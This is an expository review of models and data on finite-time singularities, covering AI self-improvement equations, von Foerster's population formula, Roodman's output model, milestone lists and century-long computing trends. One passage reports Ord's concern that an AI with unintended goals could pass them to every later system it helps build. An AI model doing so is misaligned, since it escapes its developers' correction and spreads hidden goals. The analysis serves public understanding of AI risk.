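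He didn't believe growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper through technologies nobody had yet invented. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. That is a bolder claim than it looks, because for c to reach 100, the equations have to hold until about six weeks before the infinity point, when the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks. Even c = 10 requires the cost to halve every five months. It's hard to see how anyone could manufacture new hardware at that pace, although software might spread that fast.

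In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a constant rate, speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If the computers do the research, speed becomes infinite. He thought the assumed effect of knowledge on speed was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. To his surprise, the singularity still occurred when computing power grew only with the square of knowledge. When computing power was merely proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no singularity.

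If machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first, their rounds take 1/n as long, and the total time for all the rounds is infinite. If they are n² times as fast, all the rounds together take only 1.64 times as long as the first. With a two-year first round, speed would become infinite after about 3.3 years. Moore's law could therefore slow from exponential to quadratic improvement per generation, and the model would still produce a singularity. Ord, who retells both models, adds that keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more labour and capital, which neither model includes.

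### A model in which AI does reach infinity

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) builds a two-stage model. At first human engineers improve AI, and the growth rate depends on their fixed intelligence, so AI's intelligence, A, grows exponentially. Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a rough measure of A, with a doubling time of eighteen months, and assumes that humans start out a hundred times more intelligent than AI. AI reaches human intelligence after ten years and then improves itself. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA², and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later, or around 2031 if the model starts in 2019. Kendiukhov regards this as an illustration and expects the real date, if there is one, to be later.

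This model differs from Ord's in assuming a generation time of zero, because Kendiukhov's AI works on its own design with whatever intelligence it has at each instant. If a generation instead took a year, and gained what the equation gives for a year of work at the previous generation's intelligence, AI would be 2.5 times as intelligent as people two years after catching up with them. It would be about 165 times as intelligent after five years and nearly 13,000 times after six.

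The delay stops intelligence from reaching infinity, but it still grows explosively because the growth model assumes that the gain per generation keeps increasing. In the first year, the new AI is 46% more intelligent than its predecessor; in the sixth, it is 77 times as intelligent. If every generation brought the same 46% gain, six years would multiply intelligence by about ten. How dangerous the finite version looks therefore depends much more on this assumption than on the delay.

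Kendiukhov shows that weakening the growth rate's dependence on AI's intelligence can also remove the singularity. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, the result is Kurzweil's double exponential. Random shocks make the date of the singularity unpredictable. In simulations with identical settings, the explosion came after about 26, 85 and 180 periods in three runs, and in some runs it didn't come within the 200 periods simulated. Strong shocks could also make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

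### Infinite on one scale and ordinary on another

Suppose an AI system fails on 5% of tasks this year, 4% next year, then 3%, 2%, 1% and finally none. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite in the last year. This measure follows an exact hyperbola to a finite-time singularity, although reliability has only risen from 95% to 100%.

Ord uses a similar example to introduce the distinction in physics between coordinate and essential singularities. A coordinate singularity comes from the coordinates used to measure something and can be removed by choosing different ones, while an essential singularity remains in every coordinate system. When Karl Schwarzschild published his description of a black hole in 1916, the equations had a singularity at the event horizon as well as at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one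 at the horizon was an artefact of the coordinates.

The time between failures has a coordinate singularity, meaning that it becomes infinite when the failure rate simply falls to zero. The same caution applies to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but a system could achieve that and still lack abilities the test leaves out. Similarly, unlimited computing efficiency might not help much with work that can't be checked automatically.

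Taking logarithms is a much milder change, because a quantity that becomes infinite still becomes infinite when counted in doublings. People can therefore disagree about whether progress is "really" exponential and still agree on whether there is a singularity, as long as neither scale has an upper limit.

Jafari and colleagues define capability as how far a system's error has fallen towards an irreducible minimum, averaged over a set of tests. Capability on this scale has an upper limit, reached when every error is at its minimum, so it could never become infinite, however the technology developed. Their theorems about infinite capability are mathematically sound, but they require a measure with no upper limit.

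### The phases Ord expects

If generation times can't fall to zero, the acceleration should stop when they reach their minimum. Ord thinks this quite likely and expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. It begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth levels off as the technology nears some ceiling.

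In an example with made-up numbers, every generation of technology is 10% better than the last. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, but none can take less than a month. Without the one-month minimum, technology would become infinitely good after ten years. With it, the acceleration stops after about nine years, when technology is ten times as good as at the start. From then on, technology roughly triples every year. At year 10 it is 23 times as good as at the start, compared with 2.6 times if every generation had taken a year.

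This gives Shestakova's steady phase a mechanism that her electrical circuit lacked. It also shows that the percentage growth rate becomes constant if each generation improves the technology by the same percentage, while the speed of growth becomes constant if each adds the same amount. Ord finds the constant percentage plausible, and his machine-speed exponential depends on it. If ideas became harder to find, so that each generation brought a smaller percentage gain, growth would slow down even if each generation took the shortest possible time.

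### Why a stretch of data can't settle the matter

The blow-up condition depends on the total time needed to pass through every level of A, up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels technology has already reached. Growth that was slow at those levels could speed up later, or the reverse, so Ord concludes that no local measurement can confirm or exclude a singularity unless we also assume the shape of the curve.

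Moravec's 1999 paper describes a singularity that gives almost no warning. In one version, people keep working at a steady pace and computers gradually add to their work. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then fourteen years before the singularity, speed is growing less than 1% faster than it would without the computers' help, a difference that ordinary data would not distinguish from Moore's law. Three years before, it is growing a little over 50% faster.

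Growth that feeds on itself can still stop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how much a gain in capability speeds up research with how much harder the next discovery becomes. Progress feeds on itself while the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. But if a research approach has a limit, the difficulty rises steeply near it and the ratio eventually falls below 1. Suppose the limit is at 100, a gain of one point speeds up research by 5%, and the added difficulty per point is 1 divided by the distance left. The ratio is 5 at the start and 2.5 halfway, and drops below 1 after 80. Measurements anywhere in the first half would show strong self-amplification, even though the process was going to stop. The paper allows that a new scientific idea might move the limit.

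Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement, and suggest that AI developers use their own records to estimate the elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1%. This elasticity equals r in the power law, and they treat a value above 1 as a warning. Ord accepts such a value as limited evidence, and thinks we should also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time could fall. The elasticity also depends on the scale used to measure capability. A quantity that follows dA/dt = A² has an elasticity of 2, but if we measure log A instead, the elasticity changes with the level.

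Even clearly accelerating growth isn't enough to show that a singularity is coming. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If it followed the power law, this growth would lead to a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would never reach one, even though it would grow about 80-million-fold in the first two years.

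Because the generation time matters so much, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report theirs. This figure would be easier to interpret than most capability scores, and a fall in it would be worth knowing about whether or not it could reach zero.

### Danger without infinity

Ord's mathematics makes a true singularity look less likely, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that one is still credible and that even a temporary speed-up could be dangerous.

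In the simplest case, progress speeds up but the curve keeps its shape. If AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the present pace. In the three years it might take to pass a law, there would be as much progress as there now is in thirty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the general point that institutions would have to handle major decisions far faster than they were designed to, with little time for trial and error.

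Ord worries that AI research would speed up more than safety research or public understanding, and that bigger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend could also pass them on to every later system it helped to build. Competition would get harsher, because a company six months behind its rival would be as far behind as a company five years behind is today.

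## Curves fitted to population, output and historical milestones

Information technology is too young to show whether superexponential growth can last for centuries, so several researchers have looked for it in longer records. The most famous attempt used world population and put the singularity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, which leads to a logistic curve. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be an exception. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and improving living conditions. They therefore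 let the growth rate rise with the population, and fitting that equation to their data gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically a simple hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

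| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for about three decades (Pielke, *Doomsday Friday*, 2026). According to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose recent essay is discussed in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), it even beat the usual demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

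That record is respectable, but we can learn little from it about the shape of the curve, because an exponential with a growth rate of 1.9% a year, chosen in hindsight, would have tracked population from 1960 to 1990 at least as closely. The two curves separate clearly only after 1990, and by then population no longer followed either of them.

### Why population left the curve

On a hyperbola, the annual growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. For the formula to hold, the population therefore had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 10% by late 2016. If women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, 10% growth would require two in five of them to give birth every year, even if nobody died.

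The demographer Dalkhat Ediev makes this point about biological limits in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He adds that population growth in recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children were dying, further falls in mortality could add little to growth.

Population growth slowed long before it reached any biological limit, because people chose to have fewer children. The world average fell from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to wallstreet-online's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep families to just over two children, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. Ediev notes that people seem to have had such a mechanism built in, since surveys almost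 everywhere find that they want about two children.

Plotting 1 divided by the population makes the departure easy to see, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date. The physicist Victor Yakovenko did this with data up to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found an approximately straight line from 1800 to 2000, pointing to a singularity in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from it. He therefore replaced the hyperbola with

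N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is a constant. This behaves like a hyperbola when 2030 is far away, but it peaks in that year at 8.23 billion people.

The new formula fits the past three centuries well, but its forecast is doubtful. The curve is symmetrical, so population has to fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, the same value the formula gives for 1998. This decline comes from the equation, since there are no data yet for the years after the peak. The United Nations already puts the population at about 8.3 billion, slightly above the World Bank figures Yakovenko used, and expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect about 9 billion around 2056 and think world fertility has probably already dropped below the level needed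 to replace each generation.

Birchenall argues that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he treated temporary conditions as a lasting law. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have made the same mistake and expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall extends the warning to AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

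### More people, more ideas

A failed forecast can still contain a correct mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any person might have a useful idea, and everyone else can then use it without using it up. Twice as many people should therefore improve technology about twice as fast. For most of history, better technology produced more food, and more food produced more people instead of richer ones. Put together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so that

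dN/dt = N²/C

This is the power law with r = 2, which has a finite-time singularity.

Kremer also tested his mechanism without fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If the mechanism was right, the regions that started with more people should have developed faster. As predicted, when Europeans arrived, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. This is better evidence for a feedback loop than a close fit to world population. But there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

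The loop broke at the step where greater wealth was supposed to lead to more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as cancelling a singularity that had been on its way, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Ediev also thinks von Foerster's formula may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge, though one that couldn't sustain the acceleration indefinitely. If so, the failure of the 2026 forecast is weak evidence about a loop made of machines, because a company can build more machines even if people don't have more children. A later section covers economic models of whether such a loop would close if machines did the research.

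### World output since 10,000 BCE

Total output may be a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate, because people now turn much of their extra wealth into higher living standards. Roodman (2020) studied the value of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He plotted output against the years left before 2047, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line, as they would for a power law that becomes infinite in 2047.

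A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman therefore built a stochastic model in which growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks push it up or down and their effects carry forward. After fitting the model to the whole series, he ran it 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. The median run reached infinity in 1527. In a sample of twenty runs, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE.

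He then started the model from actual output in 2019. The median explosion year became 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. Roodman's calculation accounts for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but assumes that the model's structure is right. Even a 1% chance that the structure is wrong would matter far more than the 1 in 10^69.

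Roodman's own test casts doubt on the model's structure. He fitted the model only to data before a given year, then checked how the next observation compared with the model's predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted distribution, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were correct, the chance of any particular three consecutive observations all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. So growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

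The gap has probably widened since. The straight line on Roodman's chart implies growth of roughly 6% a year in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) puts actual growth from 2019 to 2022 at about 3% a year. Output seems to be falling below its curve, as population did. One slow decade wouldn't refute a model with random shocks, though, and Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

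Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, because innovations take time to spread, a delay much like Ord's generation time. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do both. In one simulation he added natural resources that growth uses up. Output accelerated much as it has in history, then collapsed along with the resources, so we can't tell from a good fit to past acceleration which of these futures to expect. He does think that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, and that it could be big, though still finite.

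### How much the ancient figures can support

The earliest figure in Roodman's series is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person per year, a standard allowance for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so before then the output series is mostly the population series multiplied by a constant. The fit to output therefore does not independently confirm the fit to population.

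The population estimates are rough. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures many researchers use, as saying that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart. On a chart with logarithmic scales, these few ancient points cover much of the line, which makes the fit look better supported than it is.

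Extending von Foerster's formula back to 10,000 BCE gives about 16 million people, roughly four times the usual estimate. Yakovenko found that a single hyperbola doesn't describe the whole period. In his data, population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated slowly until around 1700, when its speed quadrupled and the curve that led to 2030 began. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

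In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson had already fitted about two million years of estimated output with three separate exponential growth modes, for hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied output by a few hundred. In this model, growth speeds up only when a new mode takes over. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that another mode could appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

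Roodman's surprises are roughly what we would expect from Hanson's account, with a sudden jump as industry took over and steady growth afterwards. But the account is also more flexible than a single power law, because every extra mode adds numbers that the researcher can adjust, and two transitions are very little evidence about a third. It could still produce a singularity, since infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time if each lasted for the same number of doublings and was a hundred times faster than the last. A hyperbola would give some warning, because growth speeds up visibly as the date approaches, whereas steady growth within one of Hanson's modes gives no indication of when the next will start.

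### Counting milestones

Some writers use historical milestones instead of population or output. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. One of his charts uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who merged earlier lists into "canonical milestones", from the first stars and the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

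Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted these intervals into rates, so that a gap of a hundred years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. For Modis's list the best-fitting curve was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation. Kurzweil had called the trend exponential, and Korotayev showed that a hyperbola fits much better. Panov's list gave a nearly identical curve with a singularity in 2027. Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev later applied the method to technology since 40,000 BCE, again with a very close fit (R² = 0.99), but with a singularity early in the twenty-second century. Korotayev takes the agreement between the first two lists and von Foerster's formula as evidence of a regularity in evolution that goes back billions of years.

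Sandberg suspects that such lists favour recent events, which suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose a historian picks events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the age. This rate follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day the historian writes the list. Modis's list is close to this pattern, with each milestone on average a little over twice as old as the next. Such spacing would produce a constant close to Korotayev's 2.054, and his singularity dates fall within a few decades of when the lists were written.

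The high R² adds little support because the rates in Modis's list span about eight powers of ten. Over such a range, typical errors of a factor of 1.8 in each rate would still leave an R² of about 0.99. The two lists are also less independent than they look. Both include stone tools, agriculture, writing, the fall of Rome, the beginning of the modern period and industrialisation, because their compilers followed the same conventional division of the past. It is also hard to say in what sense the collapse of the communist bloc and the origin of life are each one event.

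Few people would dispute that technology has changed more in the last two centuries than in the two before them. But the method could produce a hyperbola ending near the present even if the true rate of change had followed a different curve. A fairer test would use lists compiled centuries ago, or count something with a fixed definition.

Patents come closer to that, though changes in law and policy affect their numbers. Bellina and colleagues examined US patents since 1800 and found that their number grew rapidly until about 1860 and then exponentially, with no singularity. The number of technology codes that the patent office uses to classify inventions grew only linearly until 1980.

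### How far the date moves

The same team also fitted hyperbolas to population, output and both milestone lists. Their dates differ from the earlier ones, sometimes by decades.

| Source of the fit | Data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1 to 1958 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
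| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |
| Korotayev | Modis's milestones | 2029 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's milestones | 2058 ± 18 |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's milestones | 2016 ± 3 |

The margins of error are much smaller than the differences between studies because each margin assumes that the chosen curve is correct. For example, Bellina and colleagues dated the population singularity to 2084, with a margin of 0.6 years. They made their hyperbola pass through the actual population of 2020, but growth had been slowing for decades by then, which pushed the date far into the future. The margin means little because population had already stopped following the curve.

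Yakovenko's fit to the data up to 1700 misses the date by more than a thousand years. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought the date was much more stable. They calculated that Elizabeth I of England, who died a century before 1700, could have predicted it to within 110 years from the population figures of her time.

The date also depends on the exponent. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. According to Yakovenko, their exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to that of a simple hyperbola. Moving the date by twenty years therefore changed the curve only modestly.

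Part of the disagreement over Modis's milestones probably comes from the year used to date them. Bellina and colleagues count his ages back from 2020, which puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in about 1970, some twenty years too late. Counting back from 2000 would move their singularity date from 2058 to 2038. They attribute the early date from Panov's list to where the series ends, and conclude that the choice of endpoint makes any such estimate rather arbitrary.

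The output dates, 2047 and 2048, agree much better. The agreement may reflect a real pattern, but the two studies use overlapping historical estimates and similar curves. The slow growth since 1990 also counts against both.

### Speeding up or slowing down

Even if the date were reliable, we couldn't infer from it what would happen then. Korotayev expects the opposite of Kurzweil's Singularity, arguing that the date marks an inflection point after which global development will systematically slow down. His formula gives about one major shift per century around 1829, which is reasonable if a shift is something like the Industrial Revolution. By 2028 it gives two a year, and it is hard to imagine what those would be. Johansen and Sornette interpret singularities more neutrally, as signs of an abrupt change of regime.

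Bellina and colleagues think the fit implies neither an explosion nor a slowdown. Their equations include no shortage of resources or other outside limit, so the singular date can't be used to predict when such a limit will take effect. If progress comes in separate steps, their model continues past its singular date of 2058. It puts the next canonical milestone in 2045 and the one after that in about 2065, although they call the second forecast purely speculative.

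They also reject the idea that one law covers both people and milestones. The number of people follows a hyperbola, but in the milestone lists only the rate of events does, and the total number of events rises much more slowly. They can explain the population curve with interactions between pairs of people, and the milestone curve with new combinations of any number of existing things. Two processes can therefore give similar dates without having the same cause.

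Population is the only case in which the predicted date has arrived, and it supports Korotayev's expectation of a slowdown. Yakovenko suggests that this happened because population growth can't keep accelerating once its timescale has shrunk to a human lifetime, a limit similar to Ord's minimum generation time. A feedback loop between AI models could have a much shorter minimum timescale, so it need not slow down at the same point.

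Roodman notes that the annual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, whereas the hyperbola required it to keep rising. The population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve for about another 25 years, so anyone comparing only the totals with the formula in 1990 would have thought the forecast was still on track.

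## A century of data on storage, bandwidth and computing speed

Engineers can measure information technology in fixed units. Bits per cubic centimetre, for example, measure storage density for both punched cards and optical disks. Some of these measurements go back to the nineteenth century. They are a better test of acceleration than a list of milestones, which depends on historians' judgement of what to include, though the choice of measure and data can still change the shape of the curve.

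### Six series tested against an exponential

The engineers Koh and Magee gathered historical data on three tasks: storing information, sending it and calculating with it. They measured performance on each task in two ways, one of which accounted for cost, giving six series. For storage, they used bits per unit of volume and bits per dollar. They concluded that all six series had grown exponentially. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) gives the rates as 19% to 37% a year, with no lasting sign of a limit.

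Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, asked whether those percentages had really stayed constant. They fitted each series with the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is the year, and α and β set the level and the pace. The shape parameter λ (lambda) decides what kind of growth it is. If λ is 1, growth is linear. As λ approaches 0 the curve becomes an exponential, and at −1 it is a simple hyperbola. This is the power law dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 − λ, so any λ below zero implies a finite-time singularity.

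A technology that is ahead of the trend one year is usually still ahead the next, so ten records from one good decade are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. An ordinary regression assumes that deviations from the trend are independent. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed them to be correlated, with a weaker correlation between records further apart in time.

Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series. Doubling times had been shrinking, and Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential model for each one.

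They then tried two other accelerating curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at whatever date fitted best. They scored each curve with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra adjustable number. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve on four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best. Only the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a finite date. The data therefore show that growth accelerated over the century, but not whether the acceleration leads to a singularity, continues more gently or happened once and stopped.

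The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to use. On the hyperbolic curve, the doubling time falls by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year, and the singularity comes when the doubling time reaches zero. If the doubling time is now eighteen months, the singularity is 14 years away for a λ of −0.15 and 43 years away for a λ of −0.05. Both values of λ are close to zero, and telling them apart would require very good data.

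In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. An innovation may need many separate advances and have to wait for the last of them. If that wait must end by some latest date, their equations make costs fall to zero on that date, and performance, which they define as 1 divided by cost, becomes infinite. The singularity comes from assuming that a latest date exists. If the wait could last indefinitely, the same mechanism would give exponential or slower growth.

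### What keeping only records does to a curve

Koh and Magee, like Nagy and colleagues, kept only record-setting points, so a machine enters the series only if it outperformed every earlier one. This is sensible when data are patchy, because nobody has to track every product, but it affects the shape of the curve.

Including only records can hide a recent slowdown, because a series of records can never fall and a pause appears only as a gap. If progress stopped for the last ten years of a series, those years would add no points, and the fitted curve would be the same as if the data had ended ten years earlier.

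A series of records can also hide progress. In Epoch AI's data on AI chips, Google's TPU v6e has the best performance per dollar. It first appears in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip had beaten it by the end of 2025, so a series of records would be flat for five quarters. Over the same period, the computing power that the average dollar bought more than doubled, as buyers moved to newer Nvidia chips. Part of the TPU's lead arises because Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but values Nvidia's chips at their sale price.

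A growing industry also produces more machines, and the best of a thousand will beat the best of ten even if the typical machine is no better. This effect is probably small. If performance typically varies by a factor of two above or below the average, the best of a thousand is about three times as good as the best of ten. By comparison, Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, estimates that computing had improved ten-million-fold before Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction.

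Joining successive technologies into one series matters much more. The storage series runs from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the computing series from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Suppose an old technology starts at 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a new one starts at 1 and improves by 40%. The new one takes the lead after about 19 years, and growth in the joined series then switches from 10% to 40%, although neither technology has accelerated. As long as each keeps its own rate, the slower one can never regain the lead, so joining them can only bend the series upwards.

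This acceleration is real, because anyone who buys the better technology benefits from it. But it can occur without a feedback loop, and it stops once the fastest-improving technology is also the best one.

According to Amaya and Magee, the top speed of wireless transmission grew by 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51% a year afterwards. They credit the change to cellular networks, which divide a region into small areas that can reuse the same frequencies. A single exponential fits the whole period poorly, and a smoothly accelerating curve would appear to fit better. Yet the number of bits per second that engineers could fit into each unit of radio spectrum grew by about 15% a year for over a century, without accelerating.

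The history of computing also divides into stages. *What Next?*, a list of research goals for information technology, reports that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors and every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) plots what a million dollars bought for particle-physics experiments over three decades. The data are real purchases, including those that set no record, and a constant doubling time of 1.3 years fits the processor data well. The same chart shows a sudden break in the price of network links, caused by deregulation and the end of Europe's state telephone monopolies. A century of data thus rules out a single constant growth rate, but a few changes in the rate, with decades of constant-rate growth between them, could explain most of the acceleration.

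### A ceiling that the data passed

Makarenko (2011) reached the opposite conclusion from much less data in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*. He used seven yearly figures for the amount of digital data the world creates, from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.) An exponential curve fitted the figures with a correlation of 0.99969, and a logistic curve with 0.99994. Makarenko preferred the logistic, which levels off at 13,200 exabytes a year and reaches 90% of that level by 2020. He concluded that society would change after 2030 without any explosion or collapse.

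He objected to the exponential mainly because it implies that by 2342 there would be more bits than elementary particles in the universe. A limit three centuries away is no reason to expect a ceiling only five times the 2012 figure.

Here is how both of his curves compare with later estimates from the market research firm IDC, in zettabytes a year.

| Year | Makarenko's logistic | The exponential he rejected | Later estimate |
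|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 2016 | 7.7 | 13 | 16 |
| 2018 | 10 | 28 | 33 |
| 2020 | 12 | 64 | 64 |
| 2025 | 13 | 480 | 218 |

The total had passed the ceiling by 2016, when it was 16 zettabytes according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Worldwide Data Will Surge to 163 Zettabytes by 2025* (2017). The disk-drive maker Seagate gave IDC's figure for 2018 as 33 zettabytes. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* estimates 64.2 zettabytes for 2020, within 1% of the value given by the rejected exponential.

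The exponential curve also failed, because it rose too fast. Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, puts the 2025 figure at 6.9 million gigabytes a second, or about 218 zettabytes a year, which is less than half the exponential's value. Growth had averaged about 28% a year since 2020, compared with 50% on the exponential, and IDC's forecast for 2029 implies about 25%. Makarenko was right that percentage growth would slow, but it slowed at a level 16 times his ceiling, and the amount added each year is still rising.

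These estimates are rough, and they count copies. Larini says that only a tenth of the data is original, and IDC found that the world kept less than 2% of what it created in 2020. Video streaming can raise the total without anyone learning anything new. IDC's forecasts were also often too low. For example, EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014) forecast 44 zettabytes in 2020.

Forecasts also affected Makarenko's own fit. *EMC Announces 3,892,179,868,480,350,000,000* (King, 2009) reports that in May 2009 the data-storage company EMC announced how many bits the world had created in 2008, using a figure from an IDC study it had sponsored. Converted to bytes, that figure is exactly Makarenko's value for 2008. The same study forecast five times as much data for 2012, and Makarenko's value for 2012 is 5.1 times his value for 2008. His last four points therefore appear to be forecasts.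 Annual growth slows from 57% to 47% across those four years, and a logistic curve fitted to such a slowdown levels off at a ceiling. Much of the evidence for levelling off came from assumptions made by IDC's analysts.

Better data might not have helped, because a logistic curve starts out so close to an exponential. Let K be the ceiling and E the exponential that the logistic follows at the beginning. The logistic formula can be rearranged as

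y = E / (1 + E/K)

The logistic is only 9% below the exponential E when E is a tenth of the ceiling K, and 50% below it when E equals K. In practice, early data distinguish the two curves even less well, because a researcher who doesn't know the true exponential will adjust its level and growth rate to fit. Makarenko's two curves differ by less than 1% in 2012, while IDC later raised its estimate for that year by about 12%, to the 2.8 zettabytes reported in Linux Magazine's *Digital Universe Projected to Reach 40ZB by 2020*.

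The high correlations don't settle the matter either. They depend mostly on the largest values, so the exponential could miss the 2006 figure by 20% and still have a correlation of 0.9997.

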